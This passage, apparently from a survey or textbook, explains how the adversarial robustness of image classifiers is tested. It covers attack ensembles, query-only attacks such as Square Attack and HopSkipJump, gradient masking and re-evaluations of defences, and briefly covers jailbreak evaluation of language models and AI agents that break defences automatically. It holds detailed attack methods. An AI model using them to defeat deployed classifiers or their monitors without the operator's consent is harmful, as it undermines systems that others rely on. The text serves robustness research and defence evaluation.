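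| Model | Accuracy on clean images | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues (2020) | 93.5 | 89.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 0.0 |
| Xiao and colleagues (2020) | 79.3 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 |
| Wang and Zhang (2019) | 92.8 | 69.6 | 29.7 | 29.1 | 66.8 | 26.9 |

A tester who ran only the first attack on the first model would have reported 89.5% instead of zero. On the second model, FAB had no effect and the gradient-free attack did best. In the last two rows, the ensemble is stronger than its best member because different attacks succeed on different images.

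Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent papers. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for 48 of them, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and more than 30 in 8. On the remaining model, it came within 0.03 points of an evaluation that used 180 restarts. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and do not claim it is the strongest possible attack.

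### Robust accuracy at every budget

AutoAttack reports one robust accuracy at one budget. The robustness–perturbation curve gives it at every budget. If d(x) is the distance from image x to the nearest error, the curve is

ρ(ε) = the share of test images with d(x) > ε.

Images the model already gets wrong have a distance of zero, so ρ(0) is the ordinary accuracy. The area under the whole curve equals the average distance over all test images.

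The curves of two models can cross. Suppose a tester measures these distances for ten images, in units of 1/255 in the ℓ∞ norm:

- Model 1: 0, 6, 9, 10, 11, 12, 12, 14, 15, 18
- Model 2: 0, 3, 5, 7, 13, 15, 17, 19, 22, 25

The table gives the resulting robust accuracy.

| Budget ε | 0 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 90% | 90% | 80% | 30% | 10% |
| Model 2 | 90% | 80% | 60% | 60% | 40% |

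At 8/255 Model 1 leads by 20 points, and at 12/255 it trails by 30. A leaderboard based only on tests at 8/255 would rank Model 1 first, although Model 2 has the larger average distance (12.6/255 compared with 10.7/255). Neither ranking is wrong, because which model is preferable depends on how large a change the attacker can make.

### Ranking the attacks themselves

A curve is only as reliable as the attack used to produce it, and papers that introduce new attacks have tested them on different models and with different amounts of computation. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) ran the same test on 102 implementations of 20 attacks, using five CIFAR-10 and four ImageNet models, both undefended and hardened. Each attack could make at most 2,000 queries per image, with each forward or backward pass counted as one query. For attacks that use a fixed perturbation budget, the test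 searched for the smallest budget at which they succeeded.

Because nobody knows the true distances, the benchmark takes the smallest perturbation that any of the attacks found for each image and builds a reference curve from these. An attack's score, called its optimality, is

(B − A) / (B − A*),

where A is the area under the attack's own curve and A* the area under the reference curve. B is the area that would result if the attack never succeeded. All three run from zero to the budget at which the reference curve reaches zero. If the distances of Model 1 above were the best known, A* would be 10.7 and B would be 0.9 × 18, or 16.2. An attack with an area of 12.9 would score 3.3/5.5, or 60%.

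On CIFAR-10, the highest-scoring attacks were σ-zero in ℓ0 (98.4%), PDPGD in ℓ1 (93.2%), DDN and APGD in ℓ2 (92.9% each), and targeted APGD in ℓ∞ (97.6%). FGSM scored only 62.9% in ℓ∞, and one version of DeepFool scored 40.6% in ℓ2. No attack scored 100%, so even the best in each norm missed some smaller perturbations that other attacks found. Nearly all the top attacks set the step length independently of the gradient's size, and none of the highest-scoring ones uses a fixed step size.

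An attack's score depended as much on the software as on the method. In ℓ1, APGD scored 90.9% in its original code but 26% in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a widely used library. ART's version makes five random starts by default instead of one, which used up the queries before the attack could try smaller budgets. On ImageNet in ℓ2, the original APGD code scored 36.2% with the cross-entropy loss, while another library's version scored 95.9% with the DLR loss. A model can therefore look robust because its tester chose the wrong package or kept its default settings. *Evaluating the Evaluators*, a 2025 summary of the benchmark by Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, advises practitioners to audit an implementation before relying on it.

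### Dividing queries among several attacks

AttackBench scores attacks one at a time and gives each the same number of queries. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (July 2026) asked which combination of attacks does best for a given total number of queries. They attacked 1,000 images on each of 30 hardened models, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet. Their pool of attacks contained seven minimum-norm methods, including FMN and a new minimum-norm form of APGD, with variants that used random restarts or aimed at particular classes. For each image, they took the smallest perturbation that any attack in the pool found. They call the curve built from these perturbations the attack frontier, and use the optimality score to measure how close a combination comes to it.

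Trying every division of the queries would take too long, so they used a greedy algorithm. It starts with no queries for any attack. At each step it calculates the gain in optimality per extra query from raising each attack's allowance, then makes the increase with the highest gain per query. If 200 more queries for one attack would add 2 points and 500 for another would add 3, it chooses the first, which adds 0.010 points per query rather than 0.006. The algorithm stops when it has allocated all the queries or no increase would improve optimality. In ℓ2 with 4,000 queries per image, it gave 1,000 to an attack called ALMA, 1,400 to PDGD and its restarts, and 1,600 to the new form of APGD with two losses.

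The algorithm chose these divisions using 17 of the models. The average optimality differed by less than 0.4 points on the 13 held-out defences, so the choices were not specific to those 17 models.

On the held-out defences, the comparison with AutoAttack gave different results for the whole curve than for the single budget at which AutoAttack normally runs. The table shows how many defences the new ensembles matched or beat AutoAttack on.

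| Norm | Whole curve, 4,000 queries | Whole curve, 12,000 queries | Usual budget, 12,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 8 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| ℓ2 | 12 of 13 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| ℓ∞ | 9 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

The result is clearest in ℓ2, where at the usual budget the ensembles with 12,000 queries lowered robust accuracy by an average of 1.5 points more than AutoAttack did. On one ImageNet model, robust accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack, 16.8% under the ensemble with 4,000 queries and 15.5% with 12,000. In ℓ∞, the norm that researchers test most, AutoAttack was ahead on 8 of the 13 defences at its usual budget, though only by 0.2 points on average.

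Croce and Hein did not design AutoAttack for whole-curve comparisons. Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets per model and drew straight lines between the results, so its curve is partly an approximation. The new ensembles did not always use fewer queries than AutoAttack, which uses few when a model fails easily and many when the model is harder to fool. In ℓ2 at the usual budget, AutoAttack used between 372 and 7,006 queries per image across the held-out defences, and fewer than 4,000 on six of them. The advantage of the new method is that the tester can set the number of queries in advance and get the whole curve from them.

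Scionis and colleagues also used AutoAttack to rank the models at each of the ten budgets. In ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 defences moved by at least five places across the budgets. In ℓ∞ on ImageNet, all ten moved by at least two. These changes in rank can exaggerate the differences between models, because nearly every model scores close to zero at very large budgets, where a fraction of a point can move a model several places. In ℓ∞, they found only one pair of models that swapped order beyond the usual budget.

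They rank defences without choosing an ε by dividing the area under each model's curve by the area under a curve that takes the best model for each image. This averages over all budgets, including some that may matter little for a given product. The ranking still depends on the norm. The CIFAR-10 model that came first in ℓ∞ was 16th of 20 in ℓ2.

### The limits of measured curves

Attacks give only upper bounds on the distance to an error, so a measured curve lies on or above the true one. More queries or better attacks can only lower it. An optimality of 99% means an attack comes close to the best result in its pool, which may be far from the true minimum. The pool of Scionis and colleagues contains only gradient-based attacks, and they acknowledge that it does not properly test models whose gradients are useless to an attacker.

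This also limits comparisons between models. Scionis and colleagues suggest rejecting a new defence after 4,000 queries if its curve is already below the curve of an established defence after 12,000, since further queries can only lower the new curve. That saves computation, but the established defence's curve is also an upper bound, and a stronger attack might lower it below the new one. The rejection therefore holds for this set of attacks and does not prove which model is more robust.

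In Croce and Hein's study, one MNIST network still classified 93.96% of digits correctly after AutoAttack was run with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. A verifier had already proved that at least 93.32% stay correctly classified under every change within that budget. The network's true robust accuracy therefore lies between these two figures, which leaves at most 64 of the 10,000 test digits undecided.

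## Locating the decision boundary from the model's answers alone

An auditor without access to a model's weights cannot compute its gradients directly, but can still send it inputs, each counted as one query, and record the answers. The number of queries a test needs depends mainly on whether the model returns a score for every class or only the predicted label.

### Estimating the gradient from scores

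If the model returns scores, the auditor can estimate its gradient by finite differences, which means changing the input slightly and measuring how much the score changes. For a small step μ in direction u,

(f(x + μu) − f(x)) / μ

approximates the slope of the score f in that direction. In the linear cat-and-dog example, raising one value with a positive weight by 0.01 raises the score by 0.0002. Dividing by 0.01 gives 0.02, which is the weight.

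Estimating the whole gradient takes one query per input value, plus one for the original image. This comes to 3,073 queries for a 32 by 32 colour image and 150,529 for a 224 by 224 one, so a PGD run of 100 steps on the larger image would take about 15 million. Most score-based attacks make a rougher estimate by measuring the slope in a limited number of random directions and averaging these directions, each weighted by its slope. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues point out in *Square Attack* (2019) that even this takes many queries on images. Some later methods therefore search only among a few patterns that account for most of the variation between images.

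### Square Attack

Square Attack, the one member of AutoAttack that needs no gradients, doesn't estimate them either. It makes random changes and keeps those that help. For an ℓ∞ budget ε, it works as follows:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, and raise or lower each colour in each stripe by ε at random.
2. Pick a square at a random position. For each colour, set the change across the whole square to either +ε or −ε at random.
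3. Query the model. If the margin of the correct class has fallen, keep the new image, and otherwise return to the previous one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the model makes an error or the queries run out.

The squares shrink on a fixed schedule. On a 224 by 224 image, they go from 50 pixels wide to 3 over a run of 10,000 queries. The shape matters because many image classifiers slide small square filters across the picture, and a square block of changed pixels completely fills more filter positions than any other shape of the same area. On ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet network, the attack needed an average of 73 queries, compared with 401 for a version that changed the same number of scattered pixels independently.

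Andriushchenko and colleagues compared Square Attack with Bandits, which estimates gradients, at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 and with at most 10,000 queries per image. On ResNet-50, Bandits failed on 1.4% of images and took 727 queries on average when it succeeded, while Square Attack failed on none. On VGG-16, Square Attack needed a median of one query, so the stripes alone were enough for at least half of the images.

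Square Attack can also find errors when a model's gradients are misleading. On an MNIST network trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks, with perturbations of ℓ2 norm up to 2.5, PGD with 100 restarts reduced robust accuracy to 36.0%, while one run of Square Attack reduced it to 2.4%.

### Boundary Attack

When a model returns only a label, most small changes to an image have no visible effect because they don't move it across the decision boundary. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, therefore started from an input that already had a different label and moved it towards the original. Their Boundary Attack begins with random noise, redrawn until the model labels it differently from the original. For a targeted attack, it begins with an image of the target class.

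At each step, the attack first moves the image in a random direction without changing its distance from the original. If the label is still wrong, the attack then moves the image slightly closer to the original and checks again. It discards any move that restores the correct label. Near a flat stretch of boundary, about half of the sideways moves should keep the wrong label. The attack shortens these moves if far fewer than half keep the wrong label, and lengthens them if half or more do.

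On ResNet-50, Boundary Attack's median perturbation was about 15% longer than DeepFool's and about a third shorter than the Carlini–Wagner attack's, although both use gradients. But Boundary Attack needed 1.2 million queries per image on average, while DeepFool needed 7 forward and 37 backward passes and the Carlini–Wagner attack needed 16,000 of each. Brendel and colleagues note that far fewer queries are enough if the tester only wants a change too small to see.

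### HopSkipJump

Boundary Attack gets little information from the moves it discards. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) uses the labels from both successful and unsuccessful moves to estimate the boundary's orientation. Like Boundary Attack, it starts from an input with a different label, and each iteration has three stages.

The first stage finds the boundary by repeatedly halving the straight line between the original and the mislabelled input. Let 0 stand for the original and 1 for the mislabelled input, and suppose that the label changes at 0.3. The attack queries the midpoint, 0.5, and gets a wrong label, so a boundary lies between 0 and 0.5. The next query, at 0.25, gets the correct label, which narrows the range to between 0.25 and 0.5. Each query halves the range, so ten queries reduce its width from 1 to about 0.001 and place the boundary between 0.2998 and 0.3008.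 The attack keeps the upper end of this range, where the model's label was wrong. If the line crosses the boundary several times, halving finds one of the crossings, which may not be the nearest to the original.

The second stage estimates the boundary's direction. The attack adds B small random displacements to the point it has just found and queries the model at each. It then averages the displacement directions u_b, counting those that give a wrong label as positive and the others as negative:

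g = (1/B) · Σ φ_b u_b, where φ_b is +1 for a wrong label and −1 for the original one.

The average direction is roughly straight across the boundary, into the region of error. In practice, the attack first subtracts the mean of the φ_b values, which reduces the random error when most of the points fall on one side of the boundary.

In the third stage, the attack steps from the boundary in direction g, halving the step until the model misclassifies the new point. The next iteration starts with another search along the line from this point to the original image. Because of the step, this line crosses the boundary closer to the original than the previous one did.

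### Why the direction costs more than the distance

Halving takes few queries because it searches for a single number, and each answer rules out half of the remaining range. With the precision that Chen and colleagues use in ℓ2, it needs 18 queries for a 32 by 32 colour image and 26 for a 224 by 224 one.

The boundary's direction, by contrast, has as many components as the image has values. Each query returns only one of two outcomes, and in high dimensions a random displacement runs almost parallel to the boundary, so the outcome depends on a small part of it. For a flat boundary and d input values, the cosine c of the angle between the estimate and the true direction is given approximately by

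c² = 2B / (2B + πd).

A cosine of 1 means the estimate is exact, and 0 means it is useless. On the smaller image, 100 queries give a cosine of about 0.14. Reaching 0.9 would take about 20,600 queries on that image and about a million on the larger one.

HopSkipJump uses rough estimates and corrects them in later iterations. It uses 100√t random points in iteration t, so 1,000 queries are enough for about five iterations. The table gives the median ℓ2 distances that Chen and colleagues report for ResNet models.

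| Test | Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, any wrong class | Boundary Attack | 2.78 | 2.34 | 0.27 |
| | HopSkipJump | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| ImageNet, any wrong class | Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| | HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| ImageNet, chosen class | Boundary Attack | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 |
| | HopSkipJump | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

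On CIFAR-10, a distance of 0.56 averages less than 3/255 per value, so 1,000 labels were enough to find a barely visible change for a typical image. Changing the label to a chosen class takes many more queries, especially on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Later methods have further reduced the number of queries needed. *ADBA* (2024) compares pairs of directions using an approximate boundary distance, and it outperformed four earlier label-only attacks on six ImageNet models.

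Halving can also map a boundary. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, used a gradient-based attack on 100 CIFAR-10 images to find directions of change that cause errors. They then used halving to measure the distance to the boundary along random mixtures of those directions. The boundary was usually close along these mixtures too, which suggests that an attack doesn't need to find one exact direction to cause an error.

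### Transfer from a substitute model

An auditor can also attack a substitute model and try the results on the target, as Biggio and colleagues did with PDF detectors. The auditor trains the substitute on similar data or on inputs that the target has labelled. This takes few queries to the target, or none until the final check. Brendel and colleagues cite work in which adversarial examples made on several substitutes at once fooled the target up to 100% of the time in some settings.

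If the target misclassifies a transferred example, the auditor has found a real error, but if it classifies them all correctly, the substitute may simply have the wrong boundary. Suppose the target is the linear cat-and-dog classifier, where the worst change of 8/255 lowers the score by 1.93 and an error requires a fall of 1.5. The auditor attacks a linear substitute and moves every value in the direction that the substitute's weights indicate. If these weights have the same signs as the target's in 80% of places, then 80% of the changes lower the target's score and 20% raise it. The score falls by only 60% of 1.93, or 1.16, and the answer stays correct. An error exists within the budget, but this attack finds one only if the signs agree in at least 89% of places.

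Developers can also make a model resist adversarial examples transferred from substitute models without removing the errors that a direct search would find. One defence trains the model on adversarial examples from several substitutes. Brendel and colleagues report that it withstood nearly all the attacks in a 2017 competition, but this does not show how well it withstands attacks developed directly against the model.

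Test conditions also affect the results. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023) found that earlier studies often fed adversarial examples to the target network without its usual resizing and cropping. Restoring these steps made the targets look less vulnerable.

### Too few queries

When tests without access to the weights are wrong, they usually make a model look more robust than it is. The simplest reason is that they stop too early. On ImageNet, HopSkipJump's median distance after 1,000 queries was nearly 12 times its median after 20,000, and the attack was still improving at 25,000. If a plot of distance against queries is still falling at the end, more queries would reduce the distance. Very different results from different starting points also suggest that the measured distance is too large. Ten runs of Boundary Attack on one image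 ended at two different perturbations of similar size, which is more reassuring than ten unrelated distances.

The number of queries should increase with the number of input values. In *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (Eniolade, 2026), AI agents carried out an audit procedure for clinical models that allows 100 steps from each of 50 starting points. That may be reasonable for a short table of patient data but would be far too few for photographs. On a deployed system, a long run of similar queries may also trigger a monitor, so auditors usually need the operator's agreement.

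### Randomised outputs

Some models add random noise to the input or the scores. *Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization* (2019) found that output noise with a variance of 10^−6 (a standard deviation of 0.001) stopped finite-difference attacks without affecting accuracy. In the linear example, a step of 0.01 in one value changes the score by only 0.0002, so this noise would hide the change.

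*Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2021) reports that adding noise to the input also interferes with random search, because the attacker can no longer tell whether a change improved the result. Label-only attacks have a similar problem because they work close to the boundary, where even slight noise can switch the label, as *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (2021) points out. One wrong answer during halving makes the search discard the half that contains the boundary, and later queries cannot recover it. Chen and colleagues found that their attack became unstable in this way on a classifier that takes a vote over randomly shifted copies of each image.

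The auditor can check for randomness by sending the same image 20 times and comparing the answers. If the scores differ, or an adversarial example works once and then fails, single queries are unreliable. The auditor must then specify in the claim how often a wrong answer has to occur to count as an error. A failed search on such a model is poor evidence of robustness, because output noise does not stop white-box or transfer attacks.

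### Rounding and resizing before the model

Most systems resize, crop, compress or round an image before classifying it. Many different inputs then become identical, and queries that compare them reveal nothing. *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems* (Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini, 2022) found that one such step could raise the mean ℓ2 distance of a standard label-only attack on an ImageNet classifier from 3.7 to 28.5. Longer runs and careful tuning did not solve the problem. Attacks that took the step into account found changes about as small as on the classifier alone, so the extra distance came from the test, not from added robustness.

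The simplest form of resizing keeps some pixels and discards the rest. Reducing an image from 1,024 to 224 pixels a side this way discards about 20 of every 21 pixels. An attack designed without knowing which pixels are kept spreads its changes over all of them. If the changes are equally large everywhere, their ℓ2 norm is √20.9, or about 4.6, times as large as necessary. The mean distance for HopSkipJump rose by the same factor, from 3.6 to 16.5.

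Rounding hides changes of less than half a brightness level, or about 0.002, so a finite-difference step of 0.001 on an image with whole brightness levels would give a slope of exactly zero. But rounding does not always defeat label-only attacks. When Chen and colleagues converted MNIST digits to pure black and white before classification, HopSkipJump still reached a median distance of 3 within 3,000 queries.

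The usual sign of rounding or resizing is that slightly different images get scores identical to the last decimal place. If changes at the image's edge never affect the scores, that suggests cropping. The auditor can ask the developer which steps come before the model, then test the classifier alone as well as the whole system. If the measured distance to the boundary is much larger for the whole system than for the classifier alone, that suggests the attack is wasting queries.

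## Checking that measured robustness is real

Rounding and resizing can defeat a label-only attack without making the model more robust, and some defences do the same to white-box attacks. When an attack misses an error, robust accuracy still counts the image as correctly classified.

### Gradient masking

Gradient masking happens when a defence makes gradients useless to an attack without removing the model's errors. Suppose the linear cat-and-dog classifier rounded its score to one decimal place. A tiny change to the picture would leave the score at 1.5, so the gradient would be zero, but the nearest error would be about as close as before.

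Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three forms:

- **Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong, either because the defence includes a step such as rounding or because the calculation is numerically unstable.
- **Stochastic gradients** occur when the defence alters the image or the network at random on every run. A gradient from a single run partly reflects that run's random choices.
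- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** occur when the defence feeds the output of one computation into the next many times. If each of 50 stages halves the gradient, about 10^−15 of it is left, and if each doubles it, it grows by a factor of about 10^15.

An attacker can get around all three problems. For shattered gradients, the attack runs the real model in the forward pass but replaces the troublesome step with a smooth approximation in the backward pass. In the rounded classifier, it would treat rounding as "no change" and recover the original weights. For stochastic gradients, the attack averages the gradient over many random runs, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT). For vanishing or exploding gradients, it can rewrite the problem in other variables or again use a smooth approximation.

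Athalye and colleagues tried these techniques on nine defences accepted at the 2018 ICLR conference, all of which claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on gradient masking, and the new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly. The other two trained the model on adversarial examples, and the attacks did not refute their claims.

One of the seven, thermometer encoding, replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. Its developers reported 50% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of about 8/255, and 80% when they also trained on adversarial examples. The new attack reduced these figures to 0% and 30%. Training on adversarial examples without the encoding gave 47%, so adding the encoding made the model less robust. Another defence resized and padded each image at random. EOT reduced its accuracy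 from 32.8% to zero, although its developers had called an attack over many random choices "computationally impossible".

### Why adaptive tests still failed

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it is used to test. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that hardly any papers on defences included one in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues re-tested 13 defences from recent leading conferences, including some detectors. They defeated all 13, although almost all had already been tested with adaptive attacks.

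The re-tests needed no new techniques, and the attacks were simpler than the original ones. Many developers had reused an attack that worked on an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Others had chosen a loss that measured success poorly, so even finding its maximum could miss an error. Some had stopped their attacks too early. Tramèr and colleagues re-tested a defence based on a diverse ensemble of networks, using larger steps, more steps, restarts and finally a second attack. Accuracy fell from 48% to 26%, 20%, 10%, 7% and then zero.

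The k-Winners-Take-All defence masks gradients on purpose. It keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the image can make the logits jump. Its developers claimed 50.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a version also trained on adversarial examples, but they had tested it with only 20 to 40 attack steps and no black-box attack that queried the model directly. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random shifts of the image at each step, and accuracy fell to 0.16%.

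These studies are now several years old, but the problem has continued. Attack ensembles such as AutoAttack have made routine testing stronger, yet *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) lists more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, reviews some newer cases. TRADES, an established way of training on adversarial examples, can mask gradients at certain settings. Defences that clean images with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, fail once the attacker computes the gradients correctly. In another form of masking, one part of the loss dominates the gradient and misdirects the attack's search. An attack designed for this problem did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences.

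### A checking procedure

Athalye and colleagues list several signs of masked gradients. The procedure below includes them, along with a check on the attack itself.

1. **Check the altered images.** Save them to disk, then use a separate program to measure each change from the original image and classify the result with the full defended model. If any change exceeds the budget, or the model's answer differs from the one the attack recorded, the attack code has a bug.
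2. **Remove the limit.** With an ℓ∞ budget of 1, an attacker can turn any image into any other, so accuracy must fall to zero. With a budget of 0.5, every image can become the same uniform grey, so a non-random model can be right on at most 10% of images if there are ten equally common classes. Higher accuracy means that the attack misses errors that certainly exist. Accuracy that stays level or rises as the budget grows, before it has reached zero, is also suspicious.
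3. **Try attacks that use no gradients.** An attacker who has the weights can also run any black-box attack, so the best white-box result should be at least as strong. If Square Attack, a transfer attack or random sampling leaves lower accuracy than PGD, the gradients are probably misleading. On thermometer encoding, transferred examples had reduced accuracy to 67% while the developers' white-box attack left it at 80%. A one-step attack that beats a many-step one is a similar sign.
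4. **Add steps and restarts.** Accuracy should level off. If it is still falling at the end, the reported figure is too high. With a randomised model, some of the fall may be luck. One of the models that Tramèr and colleagues tested misclassified unaltered digits 5% to 10% of the time. At 5%, submitting the same digit 20 times would produce at least one error with a probability of 64%.
5. **Compare the loss with the gradient.** A small step along the gradient should raise the loss by roughly the amount that the gradient predicts. If the loss stays flat, jumps or changes from run to run, the gradient is a poor guide. On k-Winners-Take-All, the loss jumped under changes of less than 0.1% of the input range.

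A defence that fails any of these checks needs to be tested with a better attack, but passing them all is not enough. Masking does not always produce these signs, so the defence still needs to be tested with an adaptive attack. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) criticises the habit of treating the signs listed by Athalye and colleagues as a sufficient test.

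### An invented evaluation that fails two checks

Suppose a developer claims 61% robust accuracy at 8/255 on a ten-class image classifier and supports the claim with these invented results.

| Attack | Budget (ℓ∞) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 91% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 1 start | 8/255 | 62% |
| PGD, 1,000 steps, 1 start | 8/255 | 61% |
| PGD, 1,000 steps, 10 starts | 8/255 | 61% |
| Square Attack, 5,000 queries | 8/255 | 44% |
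| PGD, 1,000 steps, 10 starts | 16/255 | 52% |
| PGD, 1,000 steps, 10 starts | 255/255 | 23% |

The developer also reports that a small step along the gradient raises the loss by about the predicted amount on nearly every image.

Two of the checks look fine. Accuracy hardly changes with 25 times as many steps or 10 times as many starts, and the loss responds to the gradient. Someone who saw only these results might accept the 61%.

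But Square Attack leaves accuracy 17 points lower than PGD does. This alone refutes the claim, because the true figure can be at most 44%. PGD may also have succeeded on images where Square Attack failed, so between 14% and 44% of images survive both attacks, depending on how much their successes overlap.

The evaluation also fails the unlimited-budget check. With a perturbation limit of 255/255, every image can be changed into one the model misclassifies, but PGD fails to find such a change for 23% of them. PGD probably stalls before it reaches one, which would explain why extra steps and restarts do not help. The developer should find the part of the model that causes this, replace it with something smoother during the attack, and test the resulting images on the original model.

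### The re-evaluation of "Ensemble everything everywhere"

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, August 2024) proposed a defence that seemed to need no training on adversarial examples. It makes four copies of an image, at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels a side, adds noise and small random shifts, then enlarges the copies to the original size and feeds them to the network together. Several layers of the network each make a prediction, because an attack that makes the final layer classify a dog as a car often leaves earlier layers still classifying it as a dog.

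CrossMax combines the layers' predictions. It subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, then subtracts each class's highest resulting score across the layers from all of that class's scores. In the released code, the third-highest result for each class becomes its final score. An attacker therefore gains little by strongly fooling one layer.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported that their model had about 72% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and about 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Adding simple training on adversarial examples raised these figures to about 78% and 51%, which would have beaten the best existing models by 5 and 9 percentage points. Attacks on the model also produced changes that people could interpret, such as cat-like features when the target was "cat". This seemed to support the claim of robustness, because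 earlier robust models had shown the same property.

A first re-evaluation, in November 2024, reported nearly zero robust accuracy, but it contained a bug. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and its 8/255 limit applied to the change from the previous round's output instead of from the original image, so the total change could reach 160/255. Fort found the error by tracking the size of the perturbation, which was 8/255 after one round, 15.8/255 after two and 23.6/255 after three (*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, 2025). The testers acknowledged the mistake.

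They then corrected the attack and combined their work with a separate evaluation by other researchers. The corrected report, *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024), found severe gradient masking. A plot of the loss around an image was full of spikes, most of which disappeared when the testers fixed the random choices. They also retrained the model's final layer so that every image was certain to have an error nearby. The original evaluation found the error in only 60% of these tests.

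The table shows how accuracy fell as they improved the attack (all figures are percentages).

| Attack at 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| The same, computed on a copy with a plain average instead of CrossMax | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| The same, with gradients averaged over random runs | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| The same, with a different loss and more averaging | 11.3 | 13.8 |
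| Best result per image from this and an adapted APGD attack | 10.9 | 13.6 |

The largest single drop on CIFAR-10 came from removing CrossMax while computing the attack. The testers then ran the altered images on the complete defence, so the defended model itself made the errors. They used only 100 images per dataset, so the results are uncertain by several percentage points, but that is far too small to explain the gap from the original figures.

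The re-evaluation covers the publicly released version, which scored 62% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. Better attacks therefore lowered its score from 62% to 11%. The 72% claimed in the original paper was for a larger model. Fort tested a stronger version with 54 layers in the ensemble and measured more than 20% on CIFAR-100. He calls this result preliminary, and a better attack could lower it.

He also argues that some successful attacks should not count. At a lecture in Lausanne, he showed the audience altered images of a house and the sea, with a short list of possible classes. Most people agreed with the model that the images showed a road and a mountain, respectively. If a permitted change alters what people see, the model's new answer is arguably right. But two examples are too few to establish how often this happens. Zhang and colleagues found that only some of the perturbations in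 their attack were interpretable.

### Language models are harder to test

Most of these checks require a budget, a loss and a clear definition of an error. Rando and colleagues argue that attacks on language models often lack all three, so robustness problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate. Text is discrete, which makes gradients less useful, and people still found worse failures by hand than automatic searches did. A defender therefore can't rely on an automatic attack to estimate the worst case.

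Measuring whether an attack succeeded is also difficult. Researchers often use a second language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, but some judges count any answer other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is harmless. An attack can also cause the judge to misclassify the model's answer. A developer who used the same judge in the defence to block every answer it flagged would get a perfect score, even if the system were still unsafe. Companies also change their models without notice, so other researchers may be unable to repeat a test.

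Some researchers reply that the difficulty comes from working on real security problems instead of simplified ones, and that defences that work most of the time may be good enough. Rando and colleagues accept that showing a real vulnerability is useful even without a precise measure of harm, but they prefer formally defined problems for research aimed at scientific understanding.

### AI agents as testers

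AutoAdvExBench measures whether AI agents can re-test defences on their own. An agent receives a defence's code and a description of the defence, usually the paper, and must write a program that produces adversarial images. The benchmark then runs the defence on those images and measures its accuracy, so no one has to judge the quality of the agent's reasoning.

To build it, Carlini and colleagues searched about 612,000 papers and found 211 distinct defences with public code. Most of the code still did not run after a few hours' work. They kept 51 implementations from 46 papers and added 24 from a self-study course, where published defences had been rewritten to be easy to analyse.

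In the conference version of *AutoAdvExBench*, published in July 2025, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report these success rates.

| Agent | Course exercises | Real research code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The two Claude models did almost equally well on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many of the real defences. Exercise scores therefore don't reliably predict performance on research code, and scores from 2025 are a poor guide to newer models. Even the best combination failed on 63% of the real defences, so an agent's failure to break a defence was weak evidence that the defence worked.

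## How robust trained models are, and why errors lie so close

Athalye and colleagues re-tested nine defences and found that only two were as robust as claimed. Both used adversarial training, in which a model learns from adversarial examples made against itself. This is still the main defence. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) note in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* that all competitive models on RobustBench, the standard public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, rely on it.

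### Adversarial training

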